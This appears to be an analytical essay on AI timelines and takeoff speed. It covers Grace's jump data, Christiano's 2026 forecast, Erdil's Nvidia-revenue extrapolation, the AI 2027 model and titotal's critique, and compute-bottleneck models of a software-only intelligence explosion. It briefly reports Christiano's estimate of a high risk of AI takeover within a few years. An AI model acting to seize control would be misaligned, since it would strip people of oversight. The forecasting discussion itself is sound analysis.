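Of the trends, 32% had at least one large, clear jump. Because the sample favoured trends likely to have jumps, Grace treated this as an upper limit for technology in general. An average trend had about one such jump per thousand years, though these jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress measured. Grace concluded that large jumps were fairly rare but more common than she had thought.

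Some of the details support Christiano. Jumps were much more common in particular features of products, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in power per kilogram, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. Grace found no substantial jump in either of the two AI trends, chess and image recognition, though two trends are a very small sample and both measured narrow skills.

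The transatlantic flight is better evidence for his critics. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for 16 years, but none could set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best liners, so gradual progress in speed and range produced a sudden drop in crossing time. Automating AI research could have a similar effect. If people are still needed for a small part of the work, they will limit how fast it can go, and research could speed up sharply when AI learns to do that part too.

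Grace's figures are less informative about an intelligence explosion than they first seem. Erdil described a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself on a roughly fixed stock of chips, as about ten years of progress in six months. That would put AI 9.5 years ahead of its old trend, just below the ten-year minimum for inclusion in the study. Changes in the rate of progress are more relevant. In a quick count, Grace found sharp changes in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump.

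### Five people in two dimensions

The table separates when people expect AI to take off from how suddenly they expect it to happen. "Early" means around 2030 or sooner.

| | Gradual | Sudden |
|---|---|---|
| **Early** | Christiano in 2026, judged by AI's abilities | Yudkowsky; Christiano in 2026, judged by world output |
| **Late** | Christiano until at least 2023; Hanson; Erdil | Byrnes |

Hanson belongs in the lower left because he thought programmers were centuries away from human-level AI and expected the next growth mode to spread across the whole economy. Erdil's dates are also late, and in Patel's November 2026 discussion he gave a software-only singularity a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Yudkowsky is in the early row because he has recently treated the danger as near, but his row is the least certain, since his argument for a sudden takeoff does not depend on a date.

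Byrnes expects takeoff to be sudden but late, and the two views are compatible. He thinks general intelligence will come from brain-like methods that researchers have not yet worked out, so he expects it to take a long time. Until those methods work well, they may look like an obscure research topic with few commercial uses. Once they do work, he expects researchers to need relatively little further effort or computing power to get from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one.

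In Christiano's terms, Byrnes accepts that a worse version will come first but denies that it will be nearly as useful as the version that follows. Language models could keep improving gradually without providing the intermediate steps to that version because, in his view, they are a different technology. A long wait would then give people little practice with the kind of AI that eventually takes off.

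### Christiano's forecast in November 2026

Christiano's dates used to be late. In a 2023 interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano*, he gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which put his median after 2040. In Patel's second *Paul Christiano* interview (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if AI development did not slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. The two forecasts may not refer to exactly the same milestone, but no plausible difference in definition would explain most of the change.

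Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking as a private citizen. A week earlier he had given the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto. In the first, which Wells (2026) quotes in *Driverless*, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

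Recent results in mathematics were one reason for the change. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results in about a month from OpenAI and Anthropic systems, and to METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had sped up. In his second lecture, he argued that mathematics had advanced more in October than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning did the same. *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Scott, 2026) reports that he acknowledged machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power. But it also attracts more investment, because AI companies want to automate their own research.

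The comparison is suggestive but limited, because a computer can check a finished proof, while researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new method works. METR's estimate is more direct evidence, since it concerns AI research itself.

This forecast keeps much of Christiano's 2018 argument. Weaker AI did come first, and it is already helping to build its successors. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that in August 2026 AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This is the partial automation that Christiano predicted, although such a steep rise gives people much less time to respond than "gradual" implies. He still does not rely on a secret ingredient or a single project far ahead of the rest.

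The economic part of his view has done worse. In the 2021 debate, gradualists expected output to grow at a wild rate for several years before AGI, according to the summary in *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. Patel asked Christiano why AI revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled.

If superintelligence arrived in late 2027, takeoff could still be slow by his definition, but only if the economy responded slowly. Suppose output grows by 3% a year until the end of 2027 and first doubles in a single year in 2029. For a four-year doubling to finish before then, output would have to grow by 83% in 2028. If the one-year doubling came in 2030 instead, growth of 37% in each of the two years before it would be enough. Takeoff could therefore count as slow merely because factories and power stations take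 time to build, even if AI had become superhuman within months.

Christiano also told Patel that there was "very little chance" of a transition that looked smooth. This partly continues his 2018 view, when he already expected AGI to arrive in a world that was going crazy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, wrote that apart from the timing, Christiano's picture was remarkably close to one he might have given in 2016. The timing matters a great deal, because Christiano once expected the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI to last years, and in his one-in-three scenario it lasts at most one year.

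His other two-thirds allows for a slower course. In the second lecture, he said AI was reasonably likely to keep improving for another ten years before progress slowed, and that there was no evidence it would slow within four years. Erdil told Patel that he disagreed with both Christiano and Kokotajlo mainly over the software-only singularity.

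## Which trend to extrapolate

Besides doubting the software-only singularity, Erdil made a simpler objection to short timelines in April 2025. People who expected human-level AI within a few years often argued that AI had improved so much over the previous five that little distance remained. Erdil answered that they were extending a trend without saying which one. No benchmark measured how much remote work AI could do. People seemed to be extending "intelligence" or "impressiveness", and nobody knew how impressive a system had to be before it could do most remote jobs. Labour's share of the US economy is closer to the outcome in question, but extending that trend gave a timeline of a century or more.

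Erdil preferred to extrapolate revenue, particularly that of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on. Nvidia publishes its accounts every quarter and sells to large technology companies as well as AI developers.

### From wages to a date

To get a date from the revenue trend, Erdil needed a level of revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work, and he used the wages that people now earn for that work. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of US wages, so those jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion. Most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs, so Erdil lowered the figure to $20 trillion.

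At the growth rates of the time, Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years, in 2032 or 2033. Erdil did not expect growth to continue at that rate. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue (a quarter's revenue multiplied by four) had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, so its growth had been linear rather than exponential. If revenue kept rising by $80 billion a year, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil thought that was much too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% under linear growth.

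Erdil's precedent for a slowdown was the dotcom boom. By his figures, the revenue of internet companies doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, but has doubled at most twice more since 2000, after inflation. The size of the boom depends heavily on what counts as an internet company. According to Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026), the 199 internet stocks that one prominent analyst tracked in October 1999 had total sales of $21 billion, so Erdil's $800 billion must include a lot of revenue from other companies. The example shows that very fast growth can stop abruptly, but it is a poor guide to how much AI revenue growth will slow.

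### The calculation with November 2026 figures

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. That is an annual rate of about $463 billion. Reaching $20 trillion a year would take a 43-fold increase, or 5.4 doublings.

If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate then falls by 30% per doubling, the second takes 1/0.7 years, or about 17 months, and the fifth takes just over four years. The total for n doublings is:

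years = (0.7⁻ⁿ − 1) / (0.7⁻¹ − 1)

The table applies this to several rates of slowdown.

| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Years to $20 trillion | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2032 |
| 10% | 7 | 2033 |
| 20% | 9 | 2036 |
| 30% (Erdil's assumption) | 14 | 2040 |
| 40% | 23 | 2049 |
| 50% (a straight line) | 42 | 2069 |

The formula lowers the growth rate in steps, once per doubling. If it falls continuously instead, Erdil's assumption gives about 17 years.

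The date without a slowdown has barely moved since April 2025 because Nvidia has kept up the growth rate that Erdil expected to fall. Nvidia was then about seven doublings short of $20 trillion. If growth had slowed as he expected, the rate would have fallen by more than 40% since then. In April 2025, the same formula would have put the slowed date about 26 years away, around 2051. Nineteen months of unexpectedly strong growth have brought it forward by about 11 years, to around 2040. This happens to match Erdil's latest median for "full automation", but Patel's account does not explain how Erdil reached that median.

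Erdil also wrote that the exact figure of 30% did not matter, because any slowdown would lead to multi-decade timelines. That was too strong even in April 2025, when a 10% slowdown would have implied a timeline of about ten years. The same slowdown now implies seven. His conclusion requires a large slowdown, and the evidence for one has become weaker.

Linear extrapolation has been the least accurate. The figures for October 2026 imply that Nvidia's annualised revenue was about $228 billion a year earlier. Adding $20 billion a quarter would have brought it to $308 billion, but it reached $463 billion, an average rise of $59 billion a quarter. Growth may still slow soon. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose by 20% from the previous quarter, and that Nvidia projected about $130 billion for the next one. That would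 be a rise of 12%, or 59% a year if that rate continued, though companies often project cautiously.

### Whether chip sales track automation

When Sharmake reposted Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter called Nvidia's revenue "a really bad proxy" for automation. It measures the resources that go into AI, but doesn't directly measure what AI produces. The commenter also argued that nobody should extend a trend without a theory of why it is happening. Another commenter offered the theory that chip manufacturers had been switching capacity from other customers to AI companies. They can do that only once, and this commenter expected the trend to end between 2027 and 2033.

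The objection about inputs is strong. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, August 2026) cited an estimate that the whole generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year. Nvidia's annualised revenue is more than twice that, so its customers are buying chips largely in the hope of earning more later. If they lost confidence, chip sales could collapse while AI kept improving.

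AI developers' revenue measures what people will pay for AI's work more directly than chip sales do. You and Bye found that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. (The total is slightly inflated because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own cut.) If revenue tripled every year from $105 billion, it would reach $20 trillion in about five years, or about 20 years with Erdil's 30% slowdown. At the faster pace of early 2026, it would take less than three years without the slowdown and about 11 with it. Replacing chip sales with developers' revenue therefore matters less than the assumption about slowing down.

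You and Bye were unsure what to assume about future revenue growth. It might come in bursts, each starting when AI becomes good enough for a new use. ChatGPT started one burst, after which OpenAI's growth slowed to threefold in 2024, and coding agents may have started another. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, but then took about four months to double again. How long the growth lasts depends on how many such uses remain and how much of the growth comes from customers still adopting what AI can already do.

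### Whether $20 trillion is the right level

Erdil's threshold assumes that customers would pay as much for AI's work as they now pay people, but competition could make it far cheaper. If AI did all remote work for a tenth of current wages, the total would be $2 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach that in about two years if its growth didn't slow, and in under three if it did. Cheaper work also creates demand for more of it, which would raise the threshold, but only part of what customers spend on AI goes to chips, which would lower it.

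Nvidia's revenue could also pass $20 trillion without full automation of remote work, if companies bought chips for robots or for work nobody does today. Fortune reported that Anthropic was telling investors its market was worth $30 trillion, which is close to Erdil's figure before he lowered it. But a company preparing to sell shares has a strong incentive to choose a large number, so Anthropic's estimate is weak evidence for either figure.

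If growth doesn't slow, an error in the threshold hardly matters, since doubling the threshold to $40 trillion adds only a year. The same change adds about seven years under Erdil's slowdown, because the later doublings of revenue take so long. The revenue method is therefore most precise when growth stays exponential, which Erdil thought unlikely.

### Extrapolating time horizons

The best-known alternative to revenue is METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. This trend measures ability directly, so improvements can show up before customers buy anything. Forecasters usually use it to predict when coding will be automated, a much earlier milestone than Erdil's.

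In its simplest form, the horizon H starts at H₀ and doubles every T₀ months:

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/T₀)

The forecaster then has to decide how long a horizon is long enough. This has the same weakness that Erdil found in "impressiveness", though the horizon is measured in units of time. The original model behind *AI 2027* forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. Lifland thought this required a horizon of 10 years. Nikola Jurkovic, who worked on the model with him, thought six weeks was enough. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, a gap of 6.3 doublings, or 28 months at the model's starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months.

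The same sensitivity appeared in April 2026, when Kokotajlo began requiring year-long tasks instead of three-year ones. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, this brings the date forward by about six months without any change in AI.

### titotal's critique

The shape of the curve caused a bigger dispute. The *AI 2027* model gave about 45% of its weight to a faster-than-exponential, or superexponential, curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then finite:

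T₀ + 0.9T₀ + 0.9²T₀ + … = T₀ / (1 − 0.9) = 10T₀

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes on forums as titotal criticized this assumption at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In it, titotal pointed out that the starting horizon has no effect on when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user had tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, and its median was 2035.

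titotal saw little reason to choose this curve over others that also rise faster than an exponential. One of the supporting arguments, that companies now release models sooner after training them, actually implied slower progress, and Lifland agreed to remove it. The model also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up research, and applied this to every curve, so even the one labelled "exponential" rose faster than an exponential.

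METR had 11 data points at the time, which could not settle which trend to extrapolate. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each, and both matched the points closely. By 2030, one curve had reached infinity, while the other gave a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, but endorsed none.

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
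|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a 10-hour horizon | Never | Never |

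These dates follow from the curves and from Lifland's and Jurkovic's thresholds, so they are not titotal's own forecasts. By April 2026 Kokotajlo thought horizons were doubling every four months, much closer to the 2024–2025 pace than to METR's long-run figure of seven months. His estimate counts against the slower curves in the table, but it fits a new, steeper exponential about as well as it fits a superexponential curve.

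titotal criticised the presentation too. A graph that the authors had shared widely, and had compared with new results, did not come from the model at all. Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model's output.

### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and published a full answer in December 2025, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. Because of the main mistake, AI's contribution to research was far too high in the model's middle years. In the model, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of those two figures, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one, which gives 1.87.

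Correcting this made the median nine months later. With other corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, Lifland's median using the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The model was much less precise than its graphs made it look, since fixing errors moved its median by more than two years, but 30% was still high enough to take seriously.

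The authors defended the superexponential curve and said they should have given it more weight, for two reasons. First, if AI becomes better than people at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite by definition, and it can reach infinity in finite time only by growing faster than an exponential. Second, long projects depend heavily on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes. Someone who can manage a 1,000-year project needs little extra skill to manage a 2,000-year one, whereas going from one minute to two may need new specialised knowledge.

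The argument from infinite horizons is sound if AI will surpass people at tasks of every length, but it does not establish when the curve starts to bend away from an exponential. Lifland guessed from his own coding experience that this would happen at task lengths between weeks and months. Until then the curve could remain almost exactly exponential, and that period covers most of the dates in dispute.

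The authors had a better answer to the nanosecond test. They thought the difficulty of a doubling depended on how capable AI already was, so a forecaster who starts from a much shorter horizon should also start with a slower doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. The Reddit user had changed only the starting horizon.

They also defended forecasting with such uncertain models. People have to make decisions that depend on when AGI will arrive, such as whether to go to law school, and the authors thought "vibes+modeling" was better than vibes alone. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz traced much of the dispute to a disagreement about how closely a model must match past data, and he thought titotal was too strict in several places.

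### Coding speed-up and revenue as new guides

The AI Futures Project had considered revenue before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) noted that the leading developers' revenue was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, and that at this rate it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gave this extrapolation some weight but preferred time horizons, because revenue trends change often and nobody knew what level of revenue would count as AGI.

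By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had similar doubts about time horizons. They wrote that it was unclear what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreements over the superexponential curve led to vastly different predictions. Titotal had made largely the same criticisms. Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to estimate how capable an Automated Coder must be, and each author chose how much weight to give each method.

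Their favourite trend was coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In the simple version, the gain (uplift minus one) doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

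The threshold is easier to interpret than a time horizon, but the current uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays Kokotajlo's date by a year, to 2029.

The evidence for the doubling time is weaker. It comes partly from Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the earlier figure was a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the later one was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo partly allowed for this by choosing a slower rate than the surveys implied. If the gain doubled only every ten months, his date would move to early 2030.

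The AI Futures Project used the leading AI developer's revenue instead of Nvidia's. It compared this revenue with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points the index rose, which took about a year. The project expected revenue growth to slow soon and assumed it was currently five- to sevenfold a year. Tying revenue to AI capabilities lets the forecast change if AI speeds up research or if data centres grow more slowly, neither of which Erdil's curve can represent.

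All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

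The model also now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. The authors also made clear that their dates assumed development as fast as technically possible.

Both Erdil and the AI Futures Project now use revenue, but their thresholds differ greatly. In a discussion of the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one suggested sign of an Automated Coder was AI coding revenue approaching the combined income of all software engineers, which is a small part of the $20 trillion in Erdil's calculation. In the group's model, automated coding then speeds up AI research. Erdil's revenue curve has no such step, because he did not expect AI to speed up progress much until it had automated a large part of the economy.

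## Whether AI research can speed itself up without more chips

If a software-only singularity happened, Erdil's revenue curve would be far too slow. Such a singularity depends on a loop that starts once AI can do the work of AI researchers. A company runs many copies of that AI on chips it already owns, and the copies find better algorithms, which get more work out of the same chips. The company can then run more copies, or smarter ones, which find the next improvements sooner. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can use a better algorithm as soon as it has trained a model with it, so the loop could repeat many times before the stock of chips had grown much.

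### When the loop accelerates

Each turn of the loop adds research capacity, but it also uses up the easiest ideas. To see which effect wins, let A be the level of software, meaning how much AI work a given chip can do, and let E be research effort. A standard model from the economics of growth is:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−b) · E^l

Here c is a constant, b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and l measures how much extra effort helps. Economists usually take l to be no more than 1, because researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(l − b), and growth accelerates only if l/b is greater than 1.

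The size of the ratio also affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. Suppose b is 0.5 and the first doubling of software takes six months. If l is 0.7, the ratio is 1.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into just under four years. If l is 0.3, the ratio is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

In 2024, Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho published a survey of ways to estimate this ratio. Whitfill and Wu (2025) report in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the three thought a ratio above 1 was possible, but that their evidence was imperfect and varied by context.

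The answer depends heavily on whether research effort includes compute as well as labour. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses growth rates of 1.1 for software, 0.85 for research labour and 1.3 for compute. Dividing software growth by labour growth alone gives a ratio of about 1.3, above the threshold of 1 at which software progress can accelerate itself. But compute was also growing and contributed to that progress. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew at about 1.15 (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), and the ratio falls slightly below 1. Without more chips, only the labour third of research effort can grow, so the effective ratio is a third of that, or about 0.3.

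On the same growth rates, the loop would accelerate only if compute accounted for less than about 16% of research effort, so lowering the weight on compute helps less than one might expect. A stronger argument for the loop is that improved software makes AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. Effort might then rise much faster than A, which would make the condition for acceleration easier to meet.

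Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* came to a more favourable view, that the feedback was strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. It also concluded that the fixed supply of computing power for experiments and the months it can take to train each new generation of AI would slow progress, but that companies could plausibly work around both obstacles.

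### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and experiments need chips. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips than before, most of the researchers might have to wait to run their experiments.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means that when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company uses about 2% more compute per worker. Above 1, economists call the inputs substitutes. Below 1 they are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. The usual formula, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is:

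pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ)

With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and the formula resembles a job that is half thinking and half waiting for experiments. If the thinking takes no time, the waiting remains, so the job goes only twice as fast. In general, unlimited labour multiplies the pace by 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity. The table shows the pace of progress when compute stays fixed, relative to a starting pace of 1.

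| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |

Small differences in elasticity change the ceiling enormously but hardly change the effect of having ten times the labour. Early experience with AI researchers could therefore look much the same whether the ceiling was 5 or 1,000.

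Epoch AI used this argument against a software-only singularity. It had no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it borrowed an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It thought this was low enough that any singularity would stall before software became ten times as efficient.

Progress could still come in a dramatic burst even with a ceiling on its pace. At 32 times the old pace, AI would make ten years of software progress in under four months, although ideas would be getting harder to find. At five times the old pace, the same progress would take two years. The sceptics' case therefore depends on an elasticity well below 1, for which the manufacturing figure is weak evidence.

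### An attempt to measure it

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' behaviour. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each observation, they compared research compute per employee with wages relative to the price of compute.

Their baseline estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per person.

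The other estimate assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models had grown so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each unit of computing became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, as they would if the experiments were essential. This estimate put the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

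Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report of how OpenAI divided its spending in 2024. They acknowledged that the second estimate could be badly wrong because this assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. They also estimated some wages from job advertisements and salary websites.

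The baseline estimate is also less secure than it looks. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They described the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but only a value below 1 implies a ceiling. Because 0.89 is so close to 1, the data can't settle whether there is a ceiling. With equal weights, any ceiling would be about 300 times the starting pace.

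The two specifications also lead to different conclusions about the loop. If the elasticity is above 1, acceleration depends on l/b, as before. If it is below 1, growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu considered this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### Forethought's replies

Tom Davidson answered the bottleneck argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). His most direct reply was that chips matter to research only because experiments run on them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of ability on the same chips. The number of experiments, which the sceptics treat as fixed, would therefore grow as the software improved.

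A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them because companies use the savings to train a stronger model. Davidson replied that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen over the previous ten years, since the largest training runs had grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. Despite this, progress in algorithms had not slowed. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, at which fewer experiments would have slowed progress, but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the field kept adding researchers, who could have made up some of the loss.

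Davidson also found ceilings of 2 or 5 hard to believe, because unlimited researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and optimise every part of the software. He considered a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo lends support to his view. They asked eight AI researchers how fast progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and the median answer was six times as fast. These are guesses by a few people about a situation none of them has seen, but they point to a weakness in the manufacturing estimates, which measure what more workers contribute and leave out what smarter or faster ones could do.

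Economists have also usually estimated the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new ways to organise production around whatever has become abundant. This takes firms years or decades, but Davidson thought fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in weeks.

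He estimated that the elasticity was most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, bottlenecks would have little effect at first but could become severe after labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Other modelling in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggested that, with compute held constant, AI progress over a year could easily average more than three times its previous speed and might average more than ten times. A thirtyfold speed-up would need a new paradigm.

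Forethought's Davidson still estimated only a 10–40% chance that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He wasn't sure that he and Epoch AI really disagreed.

### Erdil's other premises

Erdil gave two further reasons for doubt in April 2025. One was that people underestimate how hard a researcher's job is to automate. When they describe research as writing code and thinking about results, they leave out the many messy details of real workplaces. He therefore expected automating AI research to be about as difficult as automating remote work in general. If so, AI would start speeding up its own research too late to bring the automation of remote work forward by much.

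Later evidence goes against this premise. By August 2026 AI was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was roughly 0.5% of what Erdil estimated people earn for remote work. Revenue understates how much work AI can do, since AI is cheap and most firms are slow to adopt it. But the gap is so wide that AI research seems easier to automate than the average office job, at least for the company that builds the AI.

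The last parts of the job may be much harder than the first, and this much of the premise remains. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He said each new model impresses people, then seems dumb after about a month, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or can't check itself. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make that person 100 times as productive. Schulman found it hard to predict how many more times this cycle would repeat.

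Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher outside the circles that usually debate AI risk, made a similar distinction a month later in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expected models to become superhuman at engineering for large clusters of chips within a few years. Much of that work can be measured, for example by training speed or the cost of an answer, so AI can check whether a change helped. Lambert even thought it reasonable to expect AI to automate research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in two to three years. But he didn't expect this to make models "dramatically different in nature".

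His reasoning suggests a different limit on the loop. Engineers can make software use a chip more fully only until it approaches the chip's maximum performance, and Lambert thought companies would capture the easy savings within a few years. Further large gains would have to come from designing chips and models together, which takes longer. Someone who expects a singularity can agree but argue that new learning methods would drive it, rather than more efficient versions of existing ones. Lambert's forecast therefore partly assumes that AI will remain much better at engineering than at finding new learning methods.

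Erdil's other premise, drawn from experience, was that most of the important software innovations had required a lot of compute to discover and worked only in large models. Studies of progress usually assume instead that better software reduces the compute needed by the same proportion for small and large models. If Erdil is right, a company short of chips could not find such innovations by experimenting on small models.

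This directly challenges Forethought's main way around the bottleneck. Researchers already test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results, and a company that can learn what it needs from models a thousandth of full size can run a thousand times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu showed that a constant advantage of this kind doesn't change the elasticity or the condition for an explosion. To avoid the bottleneck this way, researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from smaller and smaller experiments. Davidson also argued that AI can improve by several routes, including better data and better tools around a model, and that only one of them has to avoid the bottleneck. Erdil's premise is plausible but untested, because nobody has measured how much recent progress came from innovations that fail at small scale.

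### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published much better evidence in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the project.

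The headline figure is METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain this lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

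According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone looking only at public models could see steady progress apart from one jump, with the model Mythos. Newer unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend, and they raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

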